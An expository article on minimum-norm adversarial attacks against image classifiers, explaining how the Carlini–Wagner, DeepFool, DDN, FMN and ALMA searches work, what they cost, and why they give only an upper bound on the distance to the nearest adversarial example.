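# Fast minimum-norm adversarial attacks and the missing bound on their error

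## The nearest adversarial example and what an attack says about it

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning classifier gives the wrong answer for it. In the standard case, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and a network that labelled the original correctly labels the altered version as something else. Research groups around Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy described the problem independently in 2013, and a large literature on attacks and defences has followed.

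Much of that literature is about the size of the smallest alteration that makes a classifier err. A classifier that errs only after a large change to an input is more robust at that input than one that errs after a tiny change. Algorithms that search for the smallest alteration are called minimum-norm attacks. The classic one comes from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016). Two later ones, DDN (decoupling direction and norm) and ALMA (augmented Lagrangian method for adversarial attacks), run the network far fewer times. But *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2023) points out that neither comes with a theoretical estimate of how close its answer is to the true minimum, and the older attack lacks one too. Nothing in the output shows whether the alteration found is the smallest possible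 or several times larger.

### Scores, margin and norms

A classifier takes an input x (for an image, the list of its pixel values), computes a score f_k(x) for each class k, and predicts the class with the highest score. Most networks also convert these scores, called logits, into probabilities, but this doesn't change their order, so the raw scores are enough here.

Write y for the correct class. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

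m(x) = f_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of f_j(x).

The answer is correct when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. When the margin is zero, the correct class ties with another class for the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two scores tie. An adversarial example for x is an input x + δ with m(x + δ) ≤ 0, where δ is the perturbation.

Papers define adversarial examples slightly differently. Brau and colleagues count a tie between classes as a failure, since a tied classification "cannot be trusted", while others require a different class to win. This hardly affects distances, because there are normally points just past the boundary that are arbitrarily close to the points on it. Papers also differ on whether x must start out correctly classified, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Here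 it must. If the classifier already gets an input wrong, the distance is zero.

The size of δ depends on the norm. The Euclidean norm ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the maximum norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. On the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1, changing one greyscale pixel from black to white has size 1.0 in both norms. The two norms differ when the change is spread over several coordinates. Shifting all 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 colour image by 8/255, a common limit in experiments, gives a maximum norm of about 0.03 and a Euclidean norm of about 1.74. Sizes in one norm therefore can't be compared directly with sizes in the other. The norm is Euclidean below unless the text names another.

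### The minimal distance

The minimal distance d(x) is the solution of a constrained minimisation:

d(x) = min ‖δ‖ subject to m(x + δ) ≤ 0.

The shortest adversarial perturbation δ always ends on the decision boundary. If it ended past the boundary, the margin would be strictly negative at x + δ. The margin is positive at x and changes continuously along the straight line to x + δ, so it would equal zero somewhere on the way. Stopping there would give a shorter perturbation that also works, so δ would not be the shortest.

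For one kind of classifier the problem has an exact answer. Take two classes and an affine margin, m(x) = w·x + c, with a fixed weight vector w and a constant c. A perturbation δ changes the margin by w·δ, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that change is at most ‖w‖‖δ‖ in size. No perturbation shorter than |w·x + c|/‖w‖ can therefore bring the margin to zero. A perturbation of exactly that length does so if it points straight against w. Hence

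d(x) = |w·x + c| / ‖w‖,

which is also the formula on which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) built the attack in *DeepFool*. With w = (3, 4), c = −0.9 and a two-pixel "image" x = (0.5, 0.1), the margin is 1.0, ‖w‖ is 5 and d(x) is 0.20. (In the maximum norm one divides by the sum of the absolute weights instead, which gives 1/7, or about 0.14.)

This derivation gives the exact minimum length because it shows that no shorter perturbation works and constructs one of that length that does.

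For an affine classifier with more than two classes, the distance to each rival class is the gap in scores divided by the length of the difference between the two weight vectors, and the smallest of these is the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The nearest rival need not be the runner-up, and a large margin doesn't by itself mean a large distance. For example, a runner-up with a gap of 2 and a length of 1 is at distance 2, while another class with a gap of 3 and a length of 6 is at distance 0.5.

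A neural network of any depth has no such formula. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes finding the nearest adversarial example as a non-convex problem that is NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers. Exact methods exist for some classes of network, but they require too much computation for large, normally trained ones. An attack is a heuristic for the same problem.

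### An upper bound without a lower one

Let the attack distance a(x) be the norm of the smallest successful perturbation that an attack found at any point in its run, which is not always the last one. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) observe in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of attack implementations, that many return only their final point even when an earlier one was better.

Any successful attack proves d(x) ≤ a(x), however crude the search was. Checking the bound only requires running the classifier once on the perturbed input and measuring that input's distance from x. Researchers also use this bound outside security. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) uses adversarial examples to bound from above the distance from a point to the boundary in the maximum norm, and it uses a less accurate attack for speed.

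Suppose an attack on a network returns 0.50. Then d(x) is at most 0.50, and it is above zero because x has a positive margin and the scores vary continuously. Every value in between remains possible, since the attack evaluated the network at only a finite number of points. Imagine a second network that has the same scores and gradients at all of those points but also has a small pocket of misclassified inputs at distance 0.01 from x, in a direction that the search never tried. With the same random choices, the attack takes the same steps on both networks and returns 0.50 for both, which is at least fifty times too large for the second. Whether trained networks contain such pockets is an empirical question that the attack's result doesn't help to answer.

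No single adversarial example can establish the missing lower bound, because a lower bound is a claim about every perturbation below some size. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) write in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that any attack method supplies an upper bound, while the lower one "is not easy to find".

Write b(x) for a certified lower bound, a number that somebody has proved to be no larger than d(x). Verifiers, programs that prove statements about a network's outputs, can supply one. The three quantities then stand in the order

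b(x) ≤ d(x) ≤ a(x),

and for positive b(x) it follows that a(x)/d(x) ≤ a(x)/b(x). The ratio a(x)/b(x) is the certified error factor, a proved limit on how many times too large the attack distance can be. If the attack returns 0.50 and a verifier proves 0.40, the attack is at most 1.25 times too large. If the verifier proves only 0.05, the factor is 10.

A factor of 10 doesn't prove that the attack is inaccurate, though. The true distance might be 0.50, with a perfect attack and a weak proof, or it might be 0.05. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compared certified lower bounds with upper bounds from projected gradient descent (PGD), a popular attack, on ten images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, measuring distance in the maximum norm. For networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the certified bounds were 1.5 to 5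 times smaller than the attack's. For networks trained to optimise a certified bound, the ratio was below 1.5. So PGD overshot by a factor of at most about 5 in the worst of these cases, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from the attack and how much from the proof.

### Pixel limits

Real images must satisfy two constraints that the definition of d(x) leaves out. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, and an image file typically stores each value as one of 256 levels. Both constraints remove candidates from the search, so the minimum distance under them can't be smaller than d(x).

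In the two-pixel example, the best perturbation is (−0.12, −0.16), which would push the second pixel from 0.1 to −0.06. If that pixel can't go below zero, the first one must change more to compensate. The best perturbation then becomes (−0.2, −0.1), and the distance rises from 0.200 to about 0.224.

A lower bound for the unconstrained problem therefore stays valid for real images, so Brau and colleagues can work without the limits when bounding the minimum from below. A perturbation that respects the limits gives an upper bound on both minima, but one that breaks them gives an upper bound only on the unconstrained minimum. Rounding to 256 levels moves the point again and may push it back across the boundary, so the check on an attack's result has to use the rounded image.

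### Why the direction of the error matters

Barring measurement errors, if an attack gets the distance to the nearest adversarial example wrong, the error is always an overestimate, which makes the network look more robust than it is.

Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened outputs, is the textbook example. It cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's 2016 attacks then succeeded on 100% of images. The older attacks had missed adversarial examples that were there all along. Gradient masking, where a defence spoils the gradients that an attack follows, is a frequent cause of such misses. Carlini and colleagues stress that this can stop the search without shrinking the set of adversarial examples.

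The pattern has persisted. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) re-examined a defence with a reported accuracy under attack of 62% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 48% on the hundred-class CIFAR-100. Attacks adapted to the defence reduced these figures to 11% and 14%, with changes of at most 8/255 in the maximum norm. An earlier version of their report gave wrong attack results because a bug made the perturbations ten times larger than the limit. Such an error makes an attack look stronger than it is, but anyone with the perturbed images can catch it by measuring them, whereas an attack that misses an adversarial example leaves no such image to measure.

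*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes a test for weak attacks. The test keeps every layer of a defended network except the last and trains a new last layer to separate points well inside a ball around x from points on its surface. By construction, the new classifier has adversarial examples within the permitted perturbation size, so a competent attack should find one. For eleven of thirteen published defences, the attack used in the original evaluation failed this test. Passing it gives no bound on d(x), however, because an attack can find an example planted at the edge of the ball and still miss a nearer one in the original network.

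### Fixed-size attacks, minimum-norm attacks and their cost

Many evaluations use a fixed-size attack, such as PGD, instead of measuring a distance. The attack takes a limit ε and looks for the worst error it can cause within that limit. A successful attack proves that d(x) ≤ ε, but a failed one doesn't prove that d(x) > ε. These evaluations usually report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right under attack at that ε.

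A minimum-norm attack instead returns a distance a(x) for each input, so one run over a dataset gives robust accuracy at every ε, which is the fraction of inputs with a(x) > ε. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) gives this as the advantage of the whole class, since one can choose ε after the attack has run. PGD must be rerun for each new ε, although bisecting over ε turns it into a rough distance estimate. Because a(x) is never below d(x), the measured curve of robust accuracy against ε never lies below the true one.

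Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Frontiers* that moving ε away from a standard benchmark's reference value shifted 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in the Euclidean ranking. They also note that the benchmark's fixed set of attacks can't be used to distinguish a strong defence from a weak attack. They propose a larger pool of minimum-norm attacks, but this still gives only upper bounds on the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

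The unit of computation for all these attacks is the pass. A forward pass runs the network on an input and gives the scores, and a backward pass gives the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would change a score. Cinà and colleagues count each as one query, because iterations aren't comparable between attacks. An attack with one forward and one backward pass per iteration runs 500 iterations in 1,000 passes. Croce and Hein's attack, by their own count, uses two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration plus three forward passes at the end, so 100 iterations without restarts take 303 passes. DeepFool typically stops after about three steps, but Brau and colleagues count two passes per class per step, which comes to about 60 passes for ten classes and 6,000 for a thousand. A paper that counts each forward and backward pair as one reports half the number for the same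 computation.

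## How Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool, DDN and ALMA search

A minimum-norm attack has to make the classifier err while keeping the perturbation small, and these two aims conflict. An attack can keep the perturbation within a given size by shortening it. Misclassification is harder to enforce, because there is no known formula for the set of misclassified inputs and so an attack can't project a point onto it. It can only run the network at one point after another and use the scores and gradients there. (This requires full access to the network's weights, which all the attacks below assume.) The attacks differ in how much computation they need mostly because they handle the misclassification constraint differently.

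A flat boundary makes a good first test. Suppose the boundary is a plane at distance 0.6 from x, and the margin falls at a constant rate g per unit of distance along the shortest line to it. Then d(x) is 0.6 and the gradient gives the right direction from the start, so an attack only has to find how far to move.

### Carlini–Wagner: a penalty whose weight has to be found

Carlini and Wagner replace the constraint with a penalty. In the version that accepts any wrong class, the attack minimises

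‖δ‖² + c · max(m(x + δ), 0).

The first term of the Carlini–Wagner objective keeps the perturbation short. The second is positive while the classifier is still right and zero once it errs, and the weight c sets the penalty for a positive margin. Carlini and Wagner tested a targeted version, which picks a wrong class in advance and penalises the perturbation until that class has the highest score.

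Carlini and Wagner tried seven penalty functions. The worst was cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which earlier attacks had favoured. Its perturbations were about three times as long as those from the best function. Its gradient averaged about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ near the closest adversarial example, so no single weight on the penalty works throughout the search. Differences between the network's raw scores change far more evenly between those two points.

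To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack doesn't search over δ directly. It searches over an unrestricted variable z and sets

x + δ = ½(tanh z + 1),

which lies between 0 and 1 for every z. Clipping the pixels after each step would also keep them in range, but it interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. The optimiser here is Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step length for each coordinate. Plain gradient descent gave equally good results but took much longer.

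Finding a suitable weight c takes much of the computation. On the flat boundary, moving a distance r straight ahead makes the objective r² + cg(0.6 − r), as long as r is below 0.6. If c is below 1.2/g, the objective is smallest at r = cg/2, which is short of the boundary, so the attack fails however long it runs. If c is 1.2/g or more, the minimum lies exactly on the boundary. For a flat boundary at any other distance the threshold is 2d(x)/g, so the right weight depends on the steepness of the scores and on the very distance the attack is supposed to measure. In this example, the attack needs a weight of at least 0.24 when g = 5 and at least 24 when g = 0.05.

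Real networks show the same spread. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018), which introduced DDN, plots the best weights the Carlini–Wagner attack found on MNIST digits. They range from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536, and adversarially trained networks often need the higher weights.

A very large weight would work in principle on the flat boundary, because every weight above the threshold has the same minimum. On a curved boundary, a large weight makes the first steps ignore the length of the perturbation and follow only the margin. The search then moves toward the place where the boundary is easiest to reach, which may not be the nearest. In Carlini and Wagner's test on MNIST, weights below 0.1 rarely produced an adversarial example, while weights above 1 always did, but with longer perturbations.

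They therefore use a modified binary search to find the smallest weight that succeeds, raising the weight after a failure, lowering it after a success, and rerunning the whole optimisation each time. With that weight, the perturbation was within 5% of "optimal" in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98%, where "optimal" means the best result the same attack achieved with any weight. These figures measure the error from a poor choice of weight and exclude any error that all the weights share.

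The original tests used 20 weights with 10,000 iterations each. Each iteration takes one forward and one backward pass, so attacking one image toward one target class takes 400,000 passes. To find the nearest adversarial example of any class, Carlini and Wagner attack every wrong class in turn and keep the closest result, which takes nine runs for ten classes. They consider the untargeted version faster but often less accurate. Many of the 10,000 iterations are a precaution, since in 92% of cases Adam came within 5% of its eventual optimum in the first 1,000.

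In the DDN paper's comparison, Rony and colleagues ran the untargeted version with nine weights, starting from 0.01, and up to 10,000 iterations for each, for a maximum of 180,000 passes. Stopping each optimisation once it ceased to improve cut the average to about 108,000 passes on MNIST, 72,000 on CIFAR-10 and 43,000 on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes. The saving depends on the networks and the implementation. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020), which introduced ALMA, reports about 172,000 passes on MNIST, 156,000 on CIFAR-10 and 135,000 on ImageNet with the same nominal budget.

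Gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, a point that is better than its surroundings but not the best overall. Carlini and Wagner therefore also start from several random points around the image, no further away than the closest adversarial example found so far. If rounding to 256 levels undoes the perturbation, they change one pixel value at a time until the image is adversarial again, which never failed in their tests.

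### DeepFool: repeated linearisation

DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, needs no weight. It applies the exact formula for affine classifiers to a network, treating the network as affine near the current point.

Let x_i be the point after i steps, with x_0 = x. For every wrong class k, the attack computes two quantities at x_i: the gap between the scores, f_y − f_k, and the gradient of that gap. Dividing the gap by the length of its gradient gives an estimated distance to the boundary with class k. The attack picks the class with the smallest estimate and steps directly towards that boundary:

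x_{i+1} = x_i − (gap / ‖gradient of gap‖²) · (gradient of gap).

The attack repeats this step, computing fresh gradients at each new point, until the predicted class changes. The perturbation is the sum of all the steps, multiplied by 1.02 because the steps often converge to a point on the boundary and not beyond it.

On the flat boundary, DeepFool's first step lands exactly on the plane and has the right length, 0.6. The final multiplication then increases the length by 2%, to 0.612.

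A curved boundary exposes a larger fault. Take an image with two pixels p and q, two classes, and the margin

m(p, q) = 1 − p − q²,

and start from x = (0, 0.5), where the margin is 0.75. The margin falls equally fast in both pixels there, so DeepFool adds 0.375 to each and arrives at (0.375, 0.875). The margin at this point is −0.14. The class has changed, and the attack stops with a perturbation of length 0.530, or 0.541 after the multiplication by 1.02.

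The step went too far because the margin falls faster as q grows. Going back along the same line to the boundary would reduce the length to 0.457. Changing q more and p less would reduce it further, to 0.442, with the perturbation ending at about (0.217, 0.885). DeepFool makes neither correction, so its answer is 22% too large.

The attack has another fault when it takes several steps. Each step is the shortest way from the current point to the linearised boundary, but the perturbation's length is measured from the original image x. The path can bend, and the attack has no mechanism for bringing the end point back towards x. In the two-class case, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues identify the procedure with Newton's method for finding a zero of a function. The description fits, because Newton's method searches for any point where the margin is zero, not the nearest one. They call their algorithm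 greedy and say that it may not converge to the optimal perturbation.

DeepFool's computation goes mainly into gradients, since each step needs one for every class, though a few steps are usually enough. Implementations often limit this work. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists the number of classes to test against and the maximum number of iterations among DeepFool's settings. With a thousand classes, testing only a few avoids computing most of the gradients, but it can leave out the class with the nearest boundary.

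When its iterations are capped, DeepFool can end without finding an adversarial example. In the DDN paper's tests, with a cap of 100 iterations, it succeeded on only 75.4% of MNIST digits and used an average of 98 gradient computations.

### DDN: a direction from the gradient, a radius from success or failure

DDN avoids the penalty by fixing the size of the perturbation at each step and adjusting it between steps. Rony and colleagues point out that searching for the worst perturbation of a given size is easier than searching for the smallest one that works, because enforcing the size limit only requires rescaling the perturbation.

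One iteration goes as follows, with ε for the current radius and η for the step length.

1. Run the network forward and backward at the current point x + δ. This gives the predicted class and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which rises as the correct class becomes less probable.
2. Add to δ a step of length η in the direction of the gradient.
3. If the current point is adversarial, multiply ε by 1 − γ. If it isn't, multiply ε by 1 + γ.
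4. Stretch or shrink the new δ until its norm equals the new ε.
5. Clip the pixels to the range from 0 to 1 and, where the test demands real image files, round them to 256 levels.

At the end, the attack returns the shortest successful perturbation from the whole run.

The second step uses only the gradient's direction. This avoids the problem Carlini and Wagner had with cross-entropy, whose gradient is tiny near a confidently classified image and grows by orders of magnitude on the way to the boundary. The third step uses only the predicted class. The attack never adds the loss to the norm, so it needs no weight to balance the two.

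By default, ε starts at 1 and γ is 0.05. The step length η falls from 1 to 0.01 over the run. Rony and colleagues derive γ from the smallest change that an image file can store, one level in one pixel, which has a norm of 1/255. If every test succeeds, the radius after K iterations is (1 − γ)^K. For rounding to produce that smallest change, the radius must fall below 1.5/255, which requires γ to be about 0.05 when K = 100.

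The flat boundary at 0.6 shows how the radius behaves when the direction is perfect. The run begins at x itself, which the classifier gets right, so the first update raises the radius from 1 to 1.05. The point at that distance is adversarial, and the cuts begin:

1.050, 0.998, 0.948, 0.900, 0.855, 0.812, 0.772, 0.733, 0.697, 0.662, 0.629, 0.597.

The tenth cut gives 0.629, which still succeeds. The eleventh gives 0.597, which fails. The radius then grows by 5%, and the next success is at 0.627. (If the attack tested radius 1 first, nine cuts would give 0.630, the tenth would fail at 0.599, and the next success would be at 0.629.)

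From here the iterations alternate between failure and success. A cut followed by an increase multiplies the radius by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so each successful perturbation is only 0.25% shorter than the one before. The best perturbation has length 0.615 after 30 iterations and 0.601 after 47. Two failures in a row then raise the radius to 0.629, and it begins shrinking again. By the 88th iteration, the best length is 0.6002.

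So even with a perfect direction, the radius approaches the boundary distance only gradually, although 100 iterations leave very little error in this case. The number of iterations needed depends heavily on how far the starting radius is from that distance. If the boundary were at 0.1, the attack would need 46 cuts before its first failure. The radius never fully converges because γ stays constant, but the answer is still accurate because the attack keeps the smallest successful perturbation it finds.

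Finding the direction is the harder part. In the curved-boundary example, DeepFool stopped at δ = (0.375, 0.375), where the gradient of the loss is proportional to (1, 1.75). This gradient leans more towards the second pixel than δ does, so a step along it turns δ towards that pixel, and the rescaling removes the unwanted change in length. As the radius shrinks, δ can keep turning until it is parallel to the gradient. This happens at the nearest boundary point, where δ is about (0.217, 0.385) and the gradient is proportional to (1, 1.77).

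At such a point, a sphere around x touches the boundary without crossing it locally, and the gradient steps no longer change the direction of the perturbation δ. Rony and colleagues describe the radius as oscillating across the boundary from then on. But the sphere can also touch the boundary at a point that is only locally nearest, while another part of the boundary lies closer to x. The gradient is parallel to δ there too, so the attack cannot distinguish the two cases.

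Each iteration takes one forward and one backward pass, so a run of 100 iterations takes 200 passes and a run of 1,000 takes 2,000. The nine-weight Carlini–Wagner attack can take up to 180,000 because it starts a new optimisation for every weight, instead of adjusting both the direction and the size of the perturbation in one continuous run.

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* extends DDN to other norms under the name FMN (fast minimum-norm attack). DDN always stretches the perturbation to the full radius, which limits the directions the search can explore when the norm favours changes to a few pixels. FMN therefore shortens a perturbation that exceeds the radius and leaves a shorter one alone, with a separate projection for each norm: the number of changed values, the sum of the absolute changes, the Euclidean norm and the maximum norm. It uses the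 margin instead of cross-entropy. Until its first success, it estimates the radius as the current norm plus the margin divided by the length of the margin's gradient, as DeepFool would. On the flat boundary this gives 0.6 immediately, without the ten cuts. After the first success it raises and lowers the radius by a factor γ as DDN does, but γ shrinks during the run, to 0.0001 in the paper's experiments, so the oscillations die down. The attack can also start from an image of another class and use ten steps of binary search to get close to the boundary. Each iteration still takes one forward and one backward pass.

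### ALMA: a penalty that adjusts itself

ALMA goes back to the penalty but adjusts its strength during the search. It is designed to work for almost any measure of distance, including measures of how different two images look to a person. A penalty suits this aim because it requires only a gradient, whereas projections like those in DDN and FMN exist only for norms with a convenient geometry.

The attack first changes the constraint. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 100 changes no prediction, but it makes the margin 100 times larger and the Carlini–Wagner weight 100 times too strong. Rony and colleagues therefore divide the margin by the gap between the highest and the third-highest score:

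t = (f_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

If the scores are 9, 7 and 4 and the first class is correct, t is 2/5, or 0.4. With scores of 900, 700 and 400, t is still 0.4. It is never above 1, and it is negative exactly when another class has a higher score than the correct one. The problem is then to minimise the distance between x + δ and x subject to t < 0.

To solve it, ALMA borrows from augmented Lagrangian methods, a standard family of algorithms for constrained optimisation. They minimise the distance plus a function P(t, β, μ), called the penalty-Lagrangian function. The multiplier μ sets the slope of P at t = 0, so it sets the price of violating the constraint slightly. The penalty weight β sets how quickly the price rises as the violation grows and falls as the point moves further into the permitted region. (The paper writes ρ for β.) ALMA uses

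P = μt + μβt² + β²t³/6 for t ≥ 0,

P = μt / (1 − βt) for t < 0.

After a minimisation, the method replaces μ with the slope of P at the current t:

P′ = μ + 2μβt + β²t²/2 for t ≥ 0,

P′ = μ / (1 − βt)² for t < 0.

So the multiplier rises while the classifier labels the input correctly and falls once the label is wrong. With μ = β = 1, for example, the new multiplier would be 2.92 at t = 0.8 and 0.69 at t = −0.2.

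This rule corrects μ automatically. Suppose again that the boundary is flat and that t falls at a constant rate g on the way to it. Moving outward by one unit adds 1 to the Euclidean distance and reduces the penalty by g · P′, so the two balance where P′ = 1/g. If μ equals 1/g, the balance lies on the boundary. If μ is too small, the balance lies short of the boundary, where t is positive, and the update raises μ. If μ is too large, the balance lies past the boundary and the update lowers μ. Carlini and Wagner find the corresponding weight, c, by running a whole optimisation for each value they try. Here the size of the violation determines the direction and amount of each change to μ.

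A textbook augmented Lagrangian method has two loops. The inner loop minimises the distance plus P, with μ and β fixed, until it has nearly converged. The outer loop then updates μ and, if the constraint has barely improved, multiplies β by a factor typically between 2 and 100. On the flat boundary, one exact inner minimisation ends where P′ = 1/g, so a single update of μ gives the right value, but each outer iteration can take many passes. Rony and colleagues found the standard version slow compared with the few hundred iterations of a typical attack, and they also needed a good rule for ending the inner loop.

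ALMA merges the two loops, updating μ at every gradient step instead of solving the inner problem to convergence. If an inner minimisation took 100 gradient steps, ten multiplier updates would take 1,000 iterations, while ALMA makes 100 updates in 100 iterations. Merging the loops also removes the need for an inner stopping rule and lets the user fix the total number of iterations in advance.

The price is instability. A multiplier computed from a half-finished search can jump to a very high value, and the penalty then dominates and drives the perturbation far past the boundary. To dampen these jumps, ALMA takes a weighted average of the old multiplier and the newly computed slope:

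new μ = α · old μ + (1 − α) · P′.

The smoothing factor α is 0.5 for runs of 100 iterations and 0.9 for runs of 1,000. In the example with t = 0.8, a factor of 0.9 raises μ from 1 to only 1.19, instead of 2.92 without smoothing. On a single MNIST digit, Rony and colleagues found a final perturbation with a norm of 2.13 without smoothing and 1.71 with it. The unsmoothed perturbation was therefore at least 24% longer than necessary, and the attack could not detect this. ALMA also keeps μ between 10⁻⁶ and 10¹² for numerical stability.

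The penalty weight β changes less often. Every ten steps, the attack multiplies it by 1.2, but only if the run hasn't yet produced an adversarial example and t hasn't fallen by at least 5% over those ten steps. A higher β helps the search cross the boundary but tends to leave a longer perturbation, which is also why Rony and colleagues chose this P. An alternative had performed better in a general comparison of such functions, but it has a smaller slope, so μ grew too slowly and β had to rise more often.

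Because distances on different scales need different step lengths, the attack chooses the first step for each image to move it by a set distance, 0.1 in the Euclidean norm. The step length stays constant until the attack finds its first adversarial example. It then falls exponentially, to one hundredth of its initial value at the end of the run, while the attack tries to shorten the perturbation. The optimiser, RMSProp with momentum, also scales the step in each coordinate by the size of recent gradients.

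Each ALMA iteration runs the network forward, computes t, updates and smooths μ, backpropagates to get the gradient of the distance plus P, takes a step, and clips the pixels. This again requires one forward and one backward pass. Like DDN, ALMA returns the shortest successful perturbation from the whole run.

Two earlier attacks also used multipliers, but they split the problem into two copies of the perturbation and used the multipliers only to make the copies agree. They still handled misclassification with a Carlini–Wagner penalty. ALMA applies the multiplier to the misclassification constraint itself, which removes the search over weights.

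### The five searches side by side

DDN, FMN and ALMA stop after a number of iterations that the user sets in advance. DeepFool stops at its first success, and the Carlini–Wagner attack stops after trying its last weight. None of these rules tests whether a shorter adversarial perturbation exists. The passes in the table are for one image and an attack that accepts any wrong class.

| Attack | What it searches over | Typical passes | Stopping rule | What one knows when it stops |
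|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | The perturbation, anew for each penalty weight c | 43,000 to 172,000 with nine weights | All weights tried, with early stopping within each | The shortest success over all weights, an upper bound on d(x) |
| DeepFool | A sequence of steps to linearised boundaries | About 60 for ten classes and three steps | The predicted class changes, or the iterations run out | If it succeeded, an upper bound on d(x), with no attempt to shorten it |
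| DDN | A direction and a radius, in one run | 200 to 2,000 | 100 to 1,000 iterations used | The shortest success, an upper bound on d(x); failures at smaller radii cover only the points tested |
| FMN | A perturbation within a changing radius, for four norms | 200 to 2,000 | 100 to 1,000 iterations used | The same as for DDN, in the chosen norm |
| ALMA | The perturbation and the multiplier μ, in one run | 200 to 2,000 | 100 to 1,000 iterations used | The shortest success, an upper bound on d(x); the final μ gives no lower bound |

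## Why a faster search does not bound its own error

The slower Carlini–Wagner attack has no guaranteed bound on its error either, so the fewer passes used by DDN and ALMA do not explain why they lack one. A bound is hard to obtain because an attack observes only limited information, the problem is computationally hard, and the theory behind the algorithms guarantees little.

### What a finite search can miss

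Take an input with a single coordinate, place it at zero, and let u be the change. Suppose the margin is

m(u) = 1 − u − 13 · max(0, −u − 0.2).

The function max(0, z) is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Many networks consist only of weighted sums and ReLUs, and a very small one computes this margin exactly.

The margin is 1 at the input. To the right, it falls by 1 per unit and reaches zero at +1.0. To the left, it rises to 1.2 at −0.2, then falls by 12 per unit and reaches zero at −0.3, so the minimal distance is 0.3.

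The gradient at the starting point leads right, away from the closer adversarial point on the left. DeepFool steps exactly 1.0 to the right and returns 1.02 after its final multiplication. The Carlini–Wagner attack, started at the input with a large enough weight, settles at +1.0. DDN also moves right and returns about 1.0. It never tests a point on the left, because rescaling a positive number keeps it positive. Its failure at points such as +0.9975 doesn't show that the radius 0.9975 is safe, because −0.9975 lies at the same radius and is adversarial.

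The attack distance is therefore 3.3 times too large, and this ratio can be made arbitrarily large. Replacing 0.2 with 2s/3 and 13 with 3(1 + s)/s moves the left boundary to −s. This changes nothing at the input or to the right of it, so the attacks take the same steps as before. With s = 0.001, the attack distance is 1,000 times too large.

The steepness on the left did change, from 12 per unit to about 3,000. A proof that the margin never changes by more than 12 per unit would give a lower bound, because a margin of 1 could not then reach zero within a distance of less than 1/12, or about 0.083. But that limit must hold across the whole neighbourhood, so a list of visited points can't establish it.

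Random starting points solve the one-dimensional case. Starts to the left of −0.2 lead to the nearer boundary and make up 40% of the interval from −1 to 1, so the chance that ten random starts all miss that region is only 0.6%. In many dimensions, random starts can have almost no chance of success. Suppose the starts that lead to the nearest adversarial example fill a ball half as wide as the ball from which the attack draws its starting points. For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, the chance of drawing one of these starts is 2⁻⁷⁸⁴, about 10⁻²³⁶.

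Nor does hiding an adversarial example take an exotic network. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, use a spike made of three ReLUs. With centre a and half-width w it is

s(z) = [max(0, z − a + w) − 2 · max(0, z − a) + max(0, z − a − w)] / w,

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 within the interval from a − w to a + w, and is zero everywhere else. One such spike for each of n pixels, and one more ReLU to combine them, give

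max(0, s₁ + … + sₙ − n + 1).

This function equals 1 at the chosen centre and 0 wherever the absolute pixel changes from the centre add up to w or more. Adding a large multiple of it to a rival class's score makes the network misclassify a small region around the centre. For an MNIST digit, this takes 2,353 extra neurons. If w is small enough for the region to avoid every point the attack visited, the scores and gradients at those points stay the same. With 256 grey levels, there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images of this size, too many to test.

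Lower bounds estimated from samples have the same weakness. CLEVER, a robustness score, evaluates the gradient at random points near x to estimate how steep the network can get. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who helped develop CLEVER, describe it as a good estimate that provides no certificate.

However, this argument covers only methods limited to the scores and gradients at the points they visit. The attacker here also has the network's weights, and a program that analysed them directly could find the pocket.

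### The difficulty of using the weights

A ReLU network is affine as long as none of its ReLUs switches between zero and positive. For one fixed pattern of zero and positive ReLUs, finding the nearest adversarial example is a convex problem that standard solvers handle well. But a network with 300 ReLUs can have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to solve one by one.

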